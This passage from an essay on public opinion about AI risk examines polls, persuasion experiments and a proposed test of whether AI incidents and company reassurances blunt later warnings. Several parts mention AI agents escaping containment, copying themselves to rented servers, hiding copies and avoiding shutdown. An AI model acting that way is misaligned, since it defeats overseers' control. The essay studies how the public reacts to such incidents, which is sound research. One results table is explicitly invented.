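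The warnings and Trump's reply to them were in the news together, so the September poll also measured their combined effect. Of the respondents, 69% had followed reports that major AI companies were calling for slower development and more oversight. The question was about AI's effect on society now, so a person could become much more afraid of what AI might do in ten years and still give the same answer.

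The same is true of Quinnipiac's question about day-to-day life. The share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good barely changed between March and September, although OpenAI's disclosure and the September warnings came in between. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals might have been alarmed by both without expecting more harm in their own daily life.

### How the wording changes the answer

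Someone who compares Quinnipiac's 73% with earlier polls might conclude that the summer's incidents nearly doubled the number of worried people. In March, 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race, according to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*. In a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults, the figure for AI was 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*

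The questions are too different for that. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". A person can be concerned about a potential threat while thinking the end of humanity is very unlikely. Asking how concerned people are may also suggest that there is something to be concerned about. Of the 73%, just over half said they were very concerned and the rest only somewhat.

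Pollsters could learn more by repeating a question with exactly the same wording. A good baseline is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey at the University of Pennsylvania, which ended two days before OpenAI's disclosure. *AI W38 Topline* reports that the survey covered 1,320 adults between June 16 and July 19, with a margin of error of 3.48 points. If the Center asked the same people again, it could measure how each person's view had changed, though it would still lack a group that had not heard the news.

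A YouGov poll of 1,287 people in December 2025 found that 75% of British adults were already concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. In September 2026, after a week of warnings, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found that worry was growing. This is some evidence that the July incident had not made Britons indifferent to AI.

### Jobs, data centres and older worries

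American opinion of AI had been getting worse for years before the July incident. When Pew first asked in 2021 whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI, about twice as many said they were more concerned as said they were more excited. By June 2026, the ratio was more than five to one.

In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting more harm than good from AI rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). It then fell by 2 points over the six months that included the Hugging Face incident. Two readings six months apart cannot show when the rise stopped, so they cannot establish that the incident and the reassurance stopped it, as a supporter of the immunization hypothesis might say. The rise may instead have ended because most people who were open to a gloomy view of AI had already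 adopted it by March.

Much of the earlier worry was about jobs and the economy rather than AI escaping human control. In March, seven in ten Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, and young people were the most pessimistic (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). McClain and Park also link young adults' growing concern to fear of losing work (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). In Britain, seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects in May (King's College London, *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work*, 2026).

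Data centres are another cause. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* reports that 65% of Americans oppose a data centre in their community, most commonly because of electricity costs and water use. Candidates argued about data centres throughout the November election campaign, so people heard bad news about AI from local politicians as well as AI researchers.

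One person can have several of these worries at once. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota quoted in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), says his main concern about AI is job losses, including his own. He also mentions the killer robots of the film *Terminator*. If he told a pollster that AI was developing too fast, the pollster would not know which worry he had in mind. A company's account of how it contained a model would not address the threat of driverless trucks to his job.

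### The political divide

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The rise among liberals is too large to be sampling error. Even if each figure had a margin of error of 6 points, the margin for the change would be about 8.5 points, less than half of the 19-point rise.

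Conservatives' steady level of worry isn't enough to show that they resisted the many warnings about AI they heard in those three years. The figures are for only two points in time, so conservatives may have become more worried and then calmed down. The figures also don't measure how conservatives would have responded to an argument presented by a researcher.

Polls that break down results by party help establish the timing. Pew's figures for the earlier survey come from *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), and the Economist/YouGov figures come from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

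| Poll | Interviews | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| YouGov | March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end humanity | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| Pew | June 2026 | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| Economist/YouGov | September 18–21, 2026 | Risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
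| AP-NORC | September 24–28, 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |

Before 2025, Republicans were the more worried party in Pew's surveys. Democrats had overtaken them by June 2026, a month before OpenAI's disclosure, so the July incident cannot have started the change. That spring, however, the research group Clearer Thinking found that political views had no significant effect on people's overall concern about AI, and that all the personal characteristics it measured explained only 8% of the differences between people.

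The gaps in the two late September polls are much larger. Trump had called the danger a hoax a week or two earlier, and his supporters may have believed him. But the questions also changed. Pew asked about a feeling, while AP-NORC asked about the pace of development, which comes closer to asking whether people agree with Trump's policy. Only repeating the same question would show how much the divide itself had widened.

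If Trump did persuade his supporters, their trust in him is a simpler explanation than inoculation. Supporters who trust him would probably become more worried if he began to warn about AI, while people who had learned counterarguments would be slower to change their minds.

His reassurance also had limits. Two weeks after his posts, 54% of Republicans still said AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Republicans were about as likely as Democrats to want the government to make human control of AI a priority.

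### Whose belief reassurance would attack

People who believe that AI is under control may have been a minority in September 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that only 25% of Americans were not so concerned, or not concerned at all, that future AI could threaten human survival. When a company answers critics, it defends what these people already think. For the 38% who are very concerned, the same answer challenges their belief that AI is dangerous, so it could protect them against later warnings only as therapeutic inoculation.

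The other 35%, who are somewhat concerned, are harder to classify. Many of them may think that companies can control today's models but might lose control of later ones. The July incident would then weaken their confidence that today's models are under control, and a good explanation from OpenAI might restore it. They would still worry about later models, because OpenAI itself says that more capable models will need stronger safeguards. Half of the people in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll gave neither a positive nor a negative answer about AI's effect on society, so many Americans may not yet have a firm belief that inoculation could protect.

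The events of 2026 also gave people who think AI is dangerous plenty of ways to answer reassurances. If a company says next year that its models are safe, they can reply that OpenAI called its own incident a warning shot and that Amodei and Altman both asked for slower development. Stating the company's reassurance and then answering it this way would be a refutational defence of the belief that AI is dangerous.

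Reassurance about containment may also fail to address what most people fear. In a Quinnipiac poll taken after a summer of news about AI agents acting on their own, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents. A stronger test environment would do little to reassure someone worried about terrorists or a hostile government using AI.

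### Trust in AI companies

Few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies, who would have to reassure them. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 45% have no trust at all in these leaders, 29% have little, 21% have some and 3% have a lot. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% say AI companies have not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society.

One premise of the immunization hypothesis is that people will accept an answer from OpenAI, and distrust makes that less likely. They may still accept one, since the retailer in Einwiller and Johar's study gained most from acknowledging criticism among the people who identified with it least. But those people just had little attachment to a shop, which is different from thinking that a company's product might kill them.

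Many adults also distrust politicians on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, only 31% approved of how Trump is handling it. Asked which party would do a better job with AI, 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job, more than chose either the Democrats or the Republicans. Trump's reassurance may therefore persuade his own supporters but few others.

People who distrust company leaders could find their warnings more persuasive, because a business is not expected to call its own product dangerous. But they may instead agree with Thickstun that such warnings are good advertising. The polls do not show which reaction was more common. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said that slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad, but many respondents may have held these views before any company leader proposed a slowdown.

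The polls also do not show how strongly people hold these opinions. In June, before OpenAI's disclosure, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried in a discussion at the magazine The Argument that it might take a crisis to make AI matter to voters. Another participant recalled that ending the constitutional right to abortion in the United States had been unpopular in advance, but that polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened. Many of the 73% who say they are concerned about human survival may have given the matter little thought, and could be easy to persuade in either direction, by a detailed argument for catastrophic risk or by a good answer to one.

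## Experiments on arguments about AI risk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a public lecture at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares gave the lecture, arguing for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions.

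Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because people chose between seven ranges and the median moved up by only one.

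How much people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Inoculation would produce a pattern like this, because people who have often heard arguments about AI catastrophe have probably also heard replies they could use against Soares. But the survey measured only how much people had heard about the arguments, not whether they had heard replies. Someone who had already read and accepted Soares's book would also have had little reason to change their estimate when he summarized it.

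The experts' first estimates might also have been so high that they had little room to rise. Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between familiarity and people's first estimates, which counts against this, though with only ten experts they could have missed a difference. The experts' downward movement came from two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have learned more from the counterarguments, such as the point that models trained on human writing may be better at interpreting human values. If so, what the experts heard that evening would explain their response without any earlier inoculation.

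The talk also probably didn't attack what most of the audience believed. They had chosen to attend a lecture about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and on average they already put the risk at about one half. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters less than three months later, only 27% thought AI was likely to cause extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). For listeners who already believed that AI is dangerous, the event was closer to a refutational defence of that belief, since Kestin raised objections and Soares answered them. It may have made them harder to reassure, but nobody tested this.

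The survey had no control group, so some people might have changed their answers even without hearing the talk. About 180 people attended, and 40 of them completed only the first survey. If listeners who disliked the talk were more likely to skip the second survey, the results would exaggerate the talk's effect.

### Arguments with and without replies

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives some evidence on how people respond to an argument when they also read counterarguments. The group asked about 570 Americans to estimate the risk of extinction or disempowerment before and after reading one of eleven short arguments. In the first of four polls, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. After reading them, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. If people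 who changed their estimates had been equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur in only about one in 80 polls.

When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments and polled 500 people, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the mean rose by 1.3 percentage points. The counterarguments therefore seem to have turned a small upward effect into a downward one. However, the two versions went to different people in different rounds, and AI Impacts itself calls the poll "small and scrappy". The counterarguments also appeared alongside the argument, so the poll shows that they can weaken an argument people are currently reading. It didn't test whether they protect people against arguments they meet later.

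Some of the change in people's estimates was probably noise. One of the eleven arguments was a control, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People found it more compelling than most of the real arguments, although it was among the three worst at raising their estimates. People also changed their answers more often when they used a slider, perhaps because a slider is hard to return to exactly the same place.

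How researchers measure change can matter much more than this. In a pilot experiment by Wilson, 79% of people said they were more concerned after reading for about three minutes about catastrophic risks from AI. That is four times the share who raised their estimates in the main AI Impacts poll. The two studies used different readings, but people who have just read about a danger may also say they are more worried because they think the researcher expects it. A test of resistance should compare people's answers before and after reading, without asking them to judge how much they have changed.

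The best evidence that warnings change beliefs comes from three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, randomly assigned people to read either no headlines or five news headlines with short introductions, all about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the effect was 0.31 points and was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

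Hoes and Gilardi gave no one a defence beforehand, so these experiments give a rough estimate of how much a warning affects people who have not recently been inoculated against it, which the 2026 polls could not provide. The effect is small, though five headlines are a much weaker attack than a detailed argument.

Other studies have found that people rank messages about extinction last, but this doesn't necessarily show resistance. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had 1,063 Americans repeatedly pick the most and least compelling of four messages. Existential risk came last of six themes, and jobs came first. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a similar result from a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults, in which extinction scored 14 out of 100 for willingness to act. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments became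 more worried after reading about extinction, and people can react this way even if they find a message about jobs more compelling.

Trippenbach and colleagues think that reminders of death make people defensive and that the danger from AI feels remote because nobody has experienced anything like it. Either could make someone dismiss an argument about catastrophic risk, even if they had never heard of an AI incident or a reply to the argument.

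### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a much longer attempt at persuasion. In spring 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with outstanding records. For eight weeks they read, debated and looked for the questions that divided them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this.

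The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard.

Each group could summarize the other's arguments well. This counts against the suspicion, which people on LessWrong who talk of "idea inoculation" might have, that the sceptics had mistaken the argument for a cruder one. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps as a guide to the future and thought that the world usually changes slowly. A person could hold these general reasons for doubt without having practised a reply to any argument about AI.

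The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds more than theory. One of the strongest examples was an independent evaluator finding that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. If they were right, such an incident would make them more open to the argument, contrary to the immunization hypothesis. But people do not always react as they predict, and a company's explanation could still persuade them that the demonstration meant little.

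### Experiments that show people an incident

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests the immunization hypothesis. A few studies contain parts of such a test.

The closest evidence comes from two focus-group studies from summer 2026, in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in late July, listeners heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and participants no longer found catastrophic risks implausible.

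This favours the view that an incident works as a warning shot, at least when people hear the larger argument minutes later. But the listeners heard no reassurance about the incident, which is part of the situation the immunization hypothesis describes. Engagious also did not assign people to the two scripts at random, published no figures and changed other parts of the script. The August version included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, followed by a real case, which gave listeners a refutational defence of the belief that AI is dangerous.

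The incident may also have persuaded people because it was a story, whether or not it was true. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study that compared several accounts of AI harm. The most compelling was an invented one about the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed, while the others came from news reports.

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), participants read about someone using an AI tool, and a randomly assigned half also read how the tool failed. The failures were ordinary, and no argument about catastrophe followed. The closest experiment on reassurance is in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). It asked people to imagine working for a company whose largest model had feelings, and varied whether they read that the company had safeguards. This clearly affected how much they supported the project, but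 the experiment did not test whether they would resist a later argument against it.

### A direct test

A direct test has to vary the incident, the reassurance and the later argument separately. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about a minor AI incident or unrelated news, followed by no message, a bare reassurance or a refuting reassurance. A week later, half of each group would read a strong argument that AI poses a catastrophic risk, and the other half would read an unrelated text of the same length. This makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 groups.

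The incident could be the earlier example of an agent that copies itself to a rented server, with the company's two statements as the reassurances. People who read unrelated news would get versions of these statements that describe the company's safeguards without mentioning Tuesday's escape. All the texts should describe the agent in similar terms, because a report that an agent "wanted to escape" might alarm people more than the same facts in plainer words. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports an experiment on whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views.

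Half of the participants assigned to read an argument about AI risk should get one that the refuting reassurance has already answered, such as the argument that a more capable agent would hide its copies. The other half should get a new one. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes a suitable argument that people will build highly competent systems that pursue goals of their own, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and lose control of the future to those systems.

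To be a good refuting reassurance, the company's statement should correct the facts of the incident and also explain why a later failure would be recoverable too. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compared the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast and found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk differ mainly in their forecasts and their views of cause and effect. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree about the current state of the technology but disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

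Researchers would measure the belief that AI is under control four times: at the start, right after the first messages, a week later, and after the final text. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) used a similar schedule for false claims about elections, with a follow-up after one week and an article about remote work and city planning as its neutral text. Participants should also list their objections to the argument and say how much precaution they want, because a near miss can change how much precaution people want without changing the probability they give.

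The table shows invented results for people who read the incident and the refuting reassurance. The first row is for the comparison group, which read neither.

| Result | Final belief, no argument | Final belief, argument | Fall | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Inoculation | 58 | 48 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Inference from weak evidence | 68 | 48 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Alarm | 45 | 25 | 20 | −0.75 |
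| Alarm and inoculation together | 45 | 35 | 10 | −0.25 |

R alone does not distinguish these results. Inoculation and inference from weak evidence give the same R, but only inoculation makes the fall smaller. In the last row, people resist the argument but still end up more worried than the comparison group. That result would support the immunization hypothesis, but not the conclusion that incidents leave the public less open to warnings on balance.

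If inoculation is at work, the fall should also be smaller after a reassurance that includes a refutation than after one that doesn't. If the incident alone makes the fall smaller, people may have thought of their own refutation, and the objections they list could show whether they did.

The test also needs the groups that read about no incident, because the immunization hypothesis gains support only if the incident and the reassurance together produce more resistance than the reassurance alone. If the company's refuting reassurance halved the fall whether or not people had read about the escape, the reassurance would have inoculated them and the incident would have added nothing.

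### Who should take part, and how many

The test should focus on people who think AI is under control, since that is the belief the inoculation is meant to protect. Researchers could identify them with a preliminary survey and analyse everyone else separately. They should also measure trust in AI companies beforehand. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found that Americans who trust these companies more are less likely to support restrictions on AI. Such people may also be more likely to accept a company's reassurance.

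The test would have to be large, because it compares one group's fall with another's. If *δ* is the difference between the two falls in standard deviations, then for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = (5.6 / *δ*)²

people. Suppose the argument is only as strong as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines and lowers belief by 0.25 standard deviations, and that inoculation prevents half of this. Then *δ* is 0.125, each group needs about 2,000 people, and the whole test needs 24,000. An argument twice as strong would reduce this to about 6,000. Testing the familiar and new arguments separately would take more, while using people's first answers to adjust for their starting beliefs would take fewer.

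Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 in *How to mobilize people on AI risk* to recruit about 1,600 people for experiments on messages about AI. At that price, recruiting 6,000 people would cost about $50,000, before any extra payment for returning a week later.

Some participants will not return, and others will give up on a long text. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* reports that 15% of people dropped out of the two groups assigned to read about misleading strategies, compared with 8% of the others. If impatient or distrustful people abandon the refuting reassurance more often than the other texts, the people left in that group could seem more resistant even if the message had no effect. Researchers should keep the texts equally long and try to question everyone they assigned, including people who stopped reading.
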